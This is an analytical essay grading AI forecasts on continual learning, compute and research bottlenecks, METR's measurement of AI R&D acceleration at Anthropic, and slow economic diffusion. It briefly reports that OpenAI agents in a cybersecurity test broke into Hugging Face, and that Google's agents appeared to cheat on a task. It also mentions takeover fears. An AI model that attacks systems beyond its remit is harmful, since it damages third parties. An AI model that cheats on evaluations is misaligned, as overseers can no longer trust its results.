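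The first is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it has learned in the same shared weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. An assistant trained only on the firm's letters might get worse at arithmetic. Developers can reduce the damage by mixing in old data, or by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Transformer compares LoRA to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for changing recipes but not for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

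The other difficulty is that reinforcement learning needs a lot of practice, and the architects can't send a client a hundred versions of the same letter to see which ones work. Karpathy described a model that tries a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets it right three times. Training then strengthens every step of those three attempts, including any mistakes.

### Research on models that keep learning

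Some researchers expected a quick solution. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google had published two designs that excited people in the field. Titans adds a small memory network that updates its weights when the input is surprising, while the main model stays the same. Nested Learning gives a model some weights that change quickly and others that change slowly, so that it can take in new information without losing the old.

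Google's test model for Nested Learning, called HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, compared with an estimated trillion for Google's leading model at the time, and the tests didn't show whether it could learn a new skill in a real setting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that HOPE probably just forgot a little less. In his view, a system that learns as people do would have to gather its own training data from whatever happens to it and work out what problem it is trying to solve. The architects' assistant does both when she realises that "no rush" is a warning.

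Work continued through 2026. In a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Stephanie Chan presented experiments on combining the context window with weight updates. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* proposes that a model can change its weights more selectively if it can tell from context which task it is doing. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has founded a company with Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* quotes Sutton calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sutton has a company to promote, and a cure for forgetting would meet only one of Liu's requirements.

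Success at continual learning would also make safety testing harder. Developers test a model before release, assuming it will stay the same afterwards, but a model that learned every night could behave differently a month after passing. Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) therefore suggests that any government inspections should happen monthly or quarterly instead of once before release.

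### Whether good notes are enough

Commenters on Ruthenis's essay had argued that engineers could build memory and planning around an LLM without a new kind of AI. *Prosaic Continual Learning* develops the memory argument. It argues that even if nobody finds a good way to update weights during use, long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work much like learning on the job.

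Patel objects that some skills can't be written down. He imagines a child who tries to play the saxophone, fails and writes notes for the next child, who also fails and adds to them. He thinks no child will read the notes and play well at the first attempt, however many children have added to them.

The saxophone analogy is weaker than it looks because it assumes the learner is a beginner. A professional saxophonist who joins a new band can learn a lot from a page of notes, and an LLM that has read millions of business letters is more like the professional. Office work also consists largely of text, which is easier to explain in written notes than finger movements are.

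But training can also make it harder for a model to adapt to an unusual way of working. Karpathy had just written nanochat, a small program for building a chatbot, and had used his own method to synchronize eight chips. The coding models he tried kept recommending the standard method, which was so common in their training data that they couldn't adapt to his. An LLM in the architects' office might likewise keep turning the owner's blunt letters into ordinary polite ones, even with written instructions not to.

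Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepted that learning on the job matters but disagreed with Patel about the cause. People learn by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and he saw no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't do the same. In his view, AI is worse than people at judging its own work and needs more examples, but both weaknesses are matters of degree and are shrinking. He thought simple training on past edits would probably fix Patel's transcript tool. He also thought that something else was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents did worse at software engineering than a person given three hours, which is too little time to learn much about the job.

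### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides the best evidence on whether models can learn in unfamiliar situations. Earlier ARC tests were fixed puzzles, but this one consists of small interactive games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then apply them on later levels.

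When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The rise came from better models, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can only repeat solutions close to their training data. A sceptic could still suspect that developers had trained their models on similar games.

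The foundation published a second score for Astra, 99.9%, on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the model each screen and carries out its moves. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The second harness used features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context as the record of a game grows.

The 37-point gap between two scores from the same model on the same day suggests that Astra had lost many points through poor handling of its own history, and that it could work out nearly all the games once the software handled that history better. This supports the commenters who wanted to treat an LLM's amnesia as an engineering problem, but how strongly depends on how general OpenAI's features are. Those features would substitute for part of what Patel says is missing if they worked equally well on a month of office correspondence,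 but not if OpenAI fitted them to games of this kind.

Neither score shows lasting learning. Managing the context doesn't change a model's weights, so without the record Astra would lose whatever it had worked out about a game. The games also have fixed rules, and a program can tell when the player has won, whereas the architects' client may change his mind and the owner may forget to tell anyone.

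A test closer to Patel's concern would use two copies of the same model. One would spend a month on the firm's correspondence, with whatever notes or weight updates its developers chose, and the other would start fresh. Both would get the same new tasks in the fifth week. If the experienced copy outperformed the fresh one by as much as a human assistant with a month's experience would outperform a newcomer, the firm would have little reason to care how the model had stored its experience.

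### Grading the forecasts

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Taylor Lunt (2025) bases a longer list of forecasts on a related limit. Lunt argues that LLMs are good at shallow thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but bad at deep thinking, in which the unconscious mind makes new connections. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can take only 96 steps before it must produce a token. Lunt compares this to solving a problem while having to stop every ten seconds, write down one word and forget everything else. The comparison overstates the limit, because an LLM keeps each layer's intermediate results for earlier tokens and can use them. But it can pass the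 results of its last layer back to its first only as a written token.

A 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. Its author thought AGI needed fundamental discoveries that might take decades. The post also cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that people find easy, on which the best models then scored below 5%. Later that year the author put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%, defining AGI as a system that matches people in reliability, adaptability, creativity and the number of examples it needs to learn something.

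| Forecast | Due | Evidence by November 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas: continual learning solved | End of 2026 | Patel still says models lack basic learning abilities | Heading for a miss |
| Patel: even chance that AI does his taxes | 2028 | No test under his conditions | Open |
| Patel: even chance that AI learns any white-collar job like a person | 2032 | Early research only | Open |
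| Karpathy: agents that could replace an employee | About 2035 | Much better coding agents | Open |
| Lunt: broad agreement that LLMs are plateauing | End of 2027 | Rapid gains in mathematics, coding and ARC-AGI-3 | Wrong so far |
| Lunt: AI beats many video games it hasn't played before | End of 2027 | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores | On course |
| Lunt: no important scientific breakthroughs by AI, except by accident | End of 2027 | The Navier–Stokes proof | Probably wrong |
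| Lunt: nothing particularly scary happens | End of 2027 | The attack on Hugging Face | Wrong |
| Lunt: no useful humanoid robots | End of 2027 | Mostly demonstrations | Right so far |
| Forum post: no AGI, and none imminent | 1 January 2030 | No AGI by the post's definition | Open |

Lunt could defend the prediction about breakthroughs, because humans directed the agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof and Lunt refused in the comments to credit AI with anything it didn't do by itself. But the agents were working on a chosen problem, so the proof was no accident. The prediction that nothing scary would happen is vaguer but still hard to defend, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

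Lunt's successes also show why a forecast should be judged separately from the theory behind it. The prediction about video games allowed for substantial progress in memory and agency, so it could come true even if the theory of deep thinking were false.

The forum post's forecast for 2030 will probably prove right under its author's strict definition, but the author was too confident. One commenter had warned that scores on the ARC puzzles might stay near zero and then jump, as they had on other benchmarks, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 did so. The author had said that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would be a sign of progress toward AGI, though not proof of it.

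### Karpathy and Patel change their minds

Karpathy revised his opinion of coding agents within months. In October 2025 he called their work "slop" and preferred to write most of nanochat himself. By January 2026 he was programming mostly in English, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, and he dated the change to December. One agent built a dashboard for analysing video in 30 minutes, a job he said would have taken him a weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

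This doesn't refute Karpathy's ten-year forecast. Willison (2025) noted at the time of the interview that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like a replacement employee, which is a much higher standard than a useful coding tool. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, Karpathy said in October 2026 that a small group of people could now do years of expert work in weeks, while most professionals still saw only a modest improvement. But his forecast rested on intuition about how fast agents would improve, which proved badly wrong within two months of the forecast.

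Patel's dates have moved further. An *AI 2027* co-author told him in June 2025 that they disagreed mainly about continual learning. The co-author gave it an even chance of arriving by the end of 2028, reasoning that AI would speed up AI research, so a discovery that seemed likely to come in 2032 would come years sooner. In December, Patel called it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build AGI. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

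By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030 and was defending an essay about AI that improves itself. He still makes his original complaint in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, where he says that models are less productive because of the learning abilities they lack, and that people are wrong to think GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

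## The forecast that compute and research bottlenecks will slow progress

Patel moved his dates earlier because he now expects AI to speed up its own development. Two other forecasts suggest slower progress. One is that much of AI's progress has come from spending on computing power, and that spending can't keep growing at its present rate. The other is that AI will speed up AI research much less than its skill at coding suggests. Because every new training method needs experiments that run on chips, a limit on spending would also slow research, unless automated research saved so much computing power that the limit hardly mattered.

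### A training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's

Ruthenis had written that by 2029 developers might train a model 10,000 times the size of GPT-4, if they still had the money. In the comments on *A Bear Case*, one reader worked out what this would take. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the target is 2 × 10²⁹. The commenter assumed that a chip of about 2029 performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and that a training run gets useful work out of it 40% of the time. Six months is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so 3 million chips would perform

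3 × 10⁶ × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

Renting 3 million chips for six months at $4 an hour each would cost about $55 billion. But a company can't rent that many of the newest chips in one place, so somebody would have to build the system for it. At $100,000 a chip, including the data centre, that would cost $300 billion. Each chip would need about 4 kilowatts, or 12 gigawatts in all. At the end of 2025, a leading AI company probably had 1 to 2 gigawatts for its research and customers combined. The owner could sell time on the system after the training run, but the commenter expected the experiments beforehand to cost so much that the total would still be near $300 billion.

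However, Ruthenis meant *effective* computing power, so a company with better algorithms could reach his 10,000-fold increase for much less money. The commenter's estimate therefore applies to only one way of improving a model.

The commenter thought a $300 billion system was possible by about 2030, but the next step looks much harder. At the same pace, a system for 2034 would cost $15 trillion, roughly half of what the United States economy produces in a year. Spending would have to grow fiftyfold in five years, more than doubling every year. At that rate, even if companies had five times as much money as expected, they would reach their limit only about two years later. The commenter could therefore place the slowdown between about 2028 and 2034 without forecasting the industry's income.

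Computing power would keep growing after that, but only as fast as chips improve. By the commenter's figures, a chip made around 2029 would do ten times the work of an H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, for twice the price. That is a fivefold gain in computing power per dollar over seven years, or about 26% a year. If spending stayed flat, a tenfold increase in computing power would take about ten years, compared with about two at the pace needed to get from GPT-4 to the $300 billion system.

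Training text may also run short. The commenter calculated that a run of this size would ideally use about 2,700 trillion tokens, about 180 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3, and thought there wouldn't be enough natural text even if the model trained on it many times. But people who are blind from birth take in far less data than others and still become intelligent. The commenter inferred that there is some way to learn a lot from little outside information, though nobody has found it for LLMs.

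Developers are roughly on the commenter's schedule so far. The largest training runs of early 2026 probably used about 10²⁷ operations, fifty times GPT-4's total. If they keep growing at that rate, they will reach 2 × 10²⁹ around the end of 2030. It is too early to test the forecast, but spending seems unlikely to double every year for much longer than the commenter allows. The forecast supports the bear case less than bears might expect, though, because if more computing power raises the chance of a breakthrough, the chance in any one year is highest while computing power is growing fastest. The commenter concluded that AI is more likely to transform the world shortly before 2030 than shortly after.

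### Ord on the price of reinforcement learning

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects the slowdown to start earlier because developers have been using reinforcement learning to improve models since 2024. A model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write 100,000 tokens before a program checks its answer, and the result, right or wrong, carries at most one bit of information.

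Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. When the model used 100 times as much computation to answer, its score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 20% to about 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much reinforcement learning to train it, the score rose only from about 33% to about 66%. To raise the score from 20% to 80% by training alone, OpenAI would have needed roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

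Early on, developers could afford such increases because they were spending so little on reinforcement learning. Suppose it takes up 1% of a training budget. Making it ten times larger adds 9% to the budget. Once it takes up half, the same step makes the budget 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's figures of January 2026, relies on the same effect. It predicts that the length of task models can handle will go back to growing more slowly in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of computing power. (The post still treats AGI within about three years as a reasonable median guess.)

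Letting a model reason for longer raises the cost of every answer. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to get a problem right, each answer costs about 100 times as much. In a 2026 discussion of his work on AI and computing power, Ord said he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Ord's curves describe what happens when a developer uses more of the same method. But methods also improve, and a given level of ability tends to get cheaper within a year or two of its first appearance. His argument would be strongest if research had stopped producing such savings. The second forecast is about whether research will produce them faster or slower from here.

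### Forty per cent of the work, ten times as fast

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI can do 40 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 40 days shrink to 4. The other 60 stay as they were, so the project takes 64 days and goes 1.56 times as fast. In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

Even if AI did its 40% of the work instantly, the 100-day project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67 times. If AI made the tasks it helps with ten times faster, it would have to help with about 56% of the work to double the project's overall pace. A lab with extremely good coding tools can therefore make only moderately faster progress.

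Ege Erdil applied similar reasoning to AI research as a whole in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. He expected it to take about twenty years before AI could do all remote work, and he doubted that AI researchers would shorten the wait by improving software on their own. Ideas for better training methods are easier to come up with than to test. If a lab has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month, it can still run only 100 with a thousand times as many researchers. Past data can't show how much this matters, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together.

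Automated researchers might get more out of each experiment by catching bugs before a run starts, testing ideas on small models and dropping weak ideas sooner. But this could make up for a fixed supply of chips only if results from small models usually hold for large ones.

Some evidence also weighs against a strict bottleneck, in which coding can speed up only as much as the rest of the work does. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding had been half of their work under such a bottleneck, they could at most have doubled their output of code, by spending all their time on the other half. Kwa (2026) tried several standard economic models of how coding and other work combine, and in all of them coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done.

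Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and concise as the old, which is generous to AI, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him. A reader of Kwa's note described a less favorable possibility in product development, where teams now write code to test many more ideas because testing has become easier, but find good ones about as often as before.

### When the loop sustains itself

The formula for bottlenecks gives the speed-up from a fixed set of tools, but bulls expect each set of tools to help improve the next. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software would let the same chips run more or smarter AI researchers, who would improve the software again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that labs could soon run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would at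 least jump to a faster pace. Whether it would keep accelerating depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out.

*The AI explosion might never happen* expresses the condition with a number, r. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. If r is above 1, the software improves faster than the problems get harder, and each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last, while an r below 1 means each takes longer. This table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that research grows in step with efficiency.

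| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

In the bottom row, the intervals shrink so quickly that an endless series of doublings would fit into about 41 months. That couldn't actually happen, because r would fall as software approached whatever limits it has, but a few years with r above 1 could still bring a great deal of progress. With r at 0.5, full automation would produce a burst of improvement that soon fades unless somebody keeps adding chips, so the slowdown in computing power would matter a lot.

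Ord also objects to the runaway case in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, arguing that economic models usually leave out the time each round of self-improvement takes. If training and testing a successor takes three months, AI can improve itself at most four times a year, however clever it is. Progress could still be faster than exponential, with each version a bigger advance than the one before. But it couldn't approach infinity by a particular date unless the time for each round also shrank toward zero.

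Ramez Naam, a futurist who foresaw the steep fall in the price of solar power, estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He based the estimate on what AI companies had published. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where a machine can generate unlimited problems and check its own answers. He also expects AI to improve itself without human help one day, but he doesn't think this will lead to runaway progress, because he expects returns to keep diminishing unless someone makes a major conceptual breakthrough.

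The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar view by looking at research spending. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports their finding that AI progress had sped up, but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find. This rising cost is useful evidence about r, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all the research, so it can't show how productive an AI researcher will be.

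### How much research AI does alone

Naam's best evidence comes from inside OpenAI, which recorded how often its models finished research tasks with and without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. On tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Naam estimates that, averaged over January to July 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the rest of the period.

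METR's tests suggest much longer times. Claude Mythos Preview could do three-hour tasks in METR's suite 80% of the time. Naam estimated a horizon of about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model of the summer, by extrapolating from Epoch AI's index of general ability. Five points on that index correspond to about one doubling of METR's horizon. Naam's estimate is 16 times what OpenAI saw on its own research. The *AI 2027* scenario had assumed about 11 hours by July 2026, which is 44 times OpenAI's figure.

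Naam grants that these are different kinds of task. There are two other reasons to discount the gap. When a researcher steps in to save time, that doesn't show the model would have failed. And as models improve, people give them harder jobs, so a 15-minute task in July may have been more demanding than one in January, and a flat line could hide some progress. Even so, anyone who expects AI to run a research programme unaided has to explain why, in mid-2026, it still needed help with one in seven of the shortest tasks.

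Anthropic's figures have moved faster. The company publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads, meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. The share was under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks, but Naam notes that it completed none with full autonomy. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution. The 26% also can't be used directly in the bottleneck formula, because a quarter of the tasks may take much more or much less than a quarter of the time.

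Anthropic initially said, in a public report in August, that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which saw the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Both versions are consistent with "not yet 2", but a reader of the public one could easily have assumed a figure like 1.3.

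### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, where they had access to scores for unreleased models and records of computing power, and interviewed about fifteen researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true multiple could be close to 1.3 or 3.

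The main public evidence on acceleration is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes METR's estimate that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. He adds that the acceleration is hard to see without the unreleased models. Someone looking only at public models could attribute the change to a single jump at Mythos. This may be why Naam, writing two months before Zvi, could cite the lack of acceleration as one of his arguments. METR's findings have made that argument out of date, at least for Anthropic.

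The 1.9 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure for all developers together was only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to grade. Progress on messier work may not have sped up as much, as Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and Ruthenis would expect such a gap.

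METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This matters for both forecasts, and it counts against a bear case that assumes progress mostly follows spending on chips, because something else sped it up.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, progress without AI would now run at about 1.2, so AI makes it roughly 1.67 times as fast. Coincidentally, this is the largest speedup the earlier example allows when AI does 40% of the work instantly. The effect on research alone would be larger. If half of the old progress came from growth in computing power, and that half hasn't changed, AI has made the other half about 2.1 times as fast. Both figures are consistent with bottlenecks, because one would expect them if AI had removed most of the delay from about half of the work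 and little from the rest.

Anthropic's own staff thought the effect was far bigger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers little weight because people had put little effort into them and because making one employee faster doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

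Outside estimates had been too low. Ryan Greenblatt had estimated a speed-up of about 1.6 times for engineers at leading labs, but expected AI progress overall to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast during the year. Zvi, who reports this, says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Since careful people who follow the data closely underestimated the acceleration, their remaining doubts about speed deserve somewhat less weight.

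Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR took no payment and was free to say when a conclusion depended on hidden evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because they relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. This record makes METR's judgement more credible.

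### Whether the acceleration will feed itself

A doubled pace doesn't show that r is above 1. A lab that gets a better tool speeds up once, even if the tool doesn't help it build a better one. The loop is strengthening only if each new model speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it down.

Several findings suggest that this may be happening. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop further progress within 12 months. The last of these bears directly on Erdil's argument, because he expects a shortage of experiments to hold automated researchers back. METR wasn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detail. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind the finding. The share of work that Claude leads is also rising quickly.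 Zvi cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year.

That extrapolation assumes the remaining work will be as easy to automate as the rest. In the formula for bottlenecks, the last part of the work has the largest effect on overall speed. Speeding up 90% of the work tenfold makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, while speeding up 99% tenfold makes it 9.2 times as fast. If the last tenth consists of choosing which expensive experiment to run, it may remain hard to automate long after the index has reached 90%. McCandlish wrote that, according to METR, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

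Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will grow with scale. Models become central to building their successors, but the more agents a lab adds, the more they repeat one another and the more gets lost between them. The essay borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each further step gets harder as people understand intelligence better. This would put r below 1, and nothing METR published rules it out.

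Patel now argues the opposite. He thinks AI research is like the mathematics that models have become so good at, because a tireless, highly skilled worker can collect many modest improvements that nobody has had time to try. The 21 small innovations of the nanoGPT speedrun suggest he may be right about the modest improvements. But mathematics doesn't have Erdil's bottleneck, because a program can check a proof almost for free, while a lab may have to spend millions of dollars to learn whether a training method still works on a large model.

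METR's report changed many people's forecasts. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and wants development to pause. Zvi thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and says he wouldn't be shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

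Naam and Erdil could still be right that there will be no runaway. But their position has become harder to defend, because bears can no longer cite a steady pace of progress as evidence that the loop is weak. The pace in 2027 should be more informative. If Anthropic's index is still rising at about twice the old rate at the end of that year, AI will have given research a large boost that is not growing. If it is rising at four times the old rate, r was probably above 1 for at least a while. A spending limit would be a poor explanation for a slowdown that early, since even the commenter who calculated the limit didn't expect it to slow progress before 2028.

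## Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because inventing a capability is only the first step and people adapt to new tools slowly. Their forecast could hold even if AI research sped up fourfold. They published their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025, two weeks after the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027* appeared.

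Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they group it with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species that will decide its own future. The essay is also partly advice, since they think people should keep control of AI and can do so without a technical breakthrough. They describe the forecast as their median outcome and give no probabilities.

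### Four stages

*AI as Normal Technology* applies an older theory of how innovations spread. In a World Bank talk of the same title, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, each with its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | LLMs | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Developing products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Capable models are not yet reliable products |
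| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and some uses are dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A better benchmark score therefore measures progress only at the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor think the later stages slow the earlier ones, because developers have used up most of what models can learn from the internet and now need experience from real use. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after about three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because each version had to work well enough on the road before engineers could collect the data for the next.

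The claim about feedback looks weaker than the rest of the theory because developers can train models on many well-specified tasks without waiting for customer feedback. It may still hold for work that is more like driving than chess.

### From a capable model to everyday use

Safety is the most obvious reason for AI to spread slowly. Epic, whose records software covers more than half of American patients, sells a tool that warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to a passage of the essay quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) suggests a reason. When researchers gave the tool only data from before a patient's tests and treatment, it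 did no better than chance. Doctors order tests when they suspect sepsis, so the tool may have been picking up their suspicion.

The hospital system MetroHealth ran the tool for a year with the alerts switched off, then adopted it only in the emergency department, as Managed Healthcare Executive's *AI beyond the buzz* reports. A better model probably wouldn't have shortened that year much, because the hospital wanted evidence from its own patients.

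Even where mistakes aren't fatal, a model that usually succeeds can be hard to turn into a product. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 insurance claims a day and gets 97% of them right. Nobody can tell which 30 it mishandled without checking them all. If checking a claim takes half as long as processing it by hand, the insurer saves about half the labour instead of 97%.

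Developers' demonstrations can hide this gap. In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had rerun the task after agents in an earlier attempt appeared to cheat. Google released neither the code nor the logs, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online. The five still thought the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no help.

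Organisations also slow AI's spread. Much of what a company knows exists only in its employees' heads, a point Patel makes too. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so the remaining delays tend to come from other parts of the work. For example, a lawyer who drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day may still wait three weeks for the other side to sign.

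In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. But projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the growth to any known skill at which radiologists beat AI.

Laws and institutions can take the longest to change. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the consequences of failing to modernise it have become obvious. In law and scientific research, competition can also offset the gains from AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to file twice as many documents, their clients may be no better off.

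### The forty-year wait for the electric factory

The essay's main precedent is the electrification of factories. The economic historian David (1990) described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electrical generator), when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3% of American homes had electric light. Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*. Both shares took until the 1920s to reach 50%.

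A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and built heavily to support them. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, describes how many owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept everything else.

The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's paper, lists the savings. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Managers could arrange machines in the order the work required and service one section without stopping the whole plant.

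Engineers had foreseen much of this by 1900. David argues that the change was delayed because it didn't pay to replace a factory that still worked. In an invented example, a steam-powered plant costs $100,000 a year to run, while an electric one would cost $80,000 a year to run and $400,000 to build. Saving $20,000 a year would be a 5% return, which isn't worth it if a loan costs 6%. Once the old plant wears out, the owner has to build a new one anyway. If a new steam plant costs $350,000, the electric one costs $50,000 more and saves $20,000 a year, a 40% return on the extra money.

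If factories last 40 years and their ages are evenly spread, owners replace one in forty each year, so half still run on steam after 20 years. This delay occurs even if every owner understands electricity and is willing to use it. Expanding industries, such as tobacco and metal products, electrified first because they were building new factories anyway.

Productivity growth in factories rose by about five percentage points in the decade after 1919, and David found that the rise correlated with the installation of motors. That supports his account, though industries building new factories would also have been buying other modern equipment.

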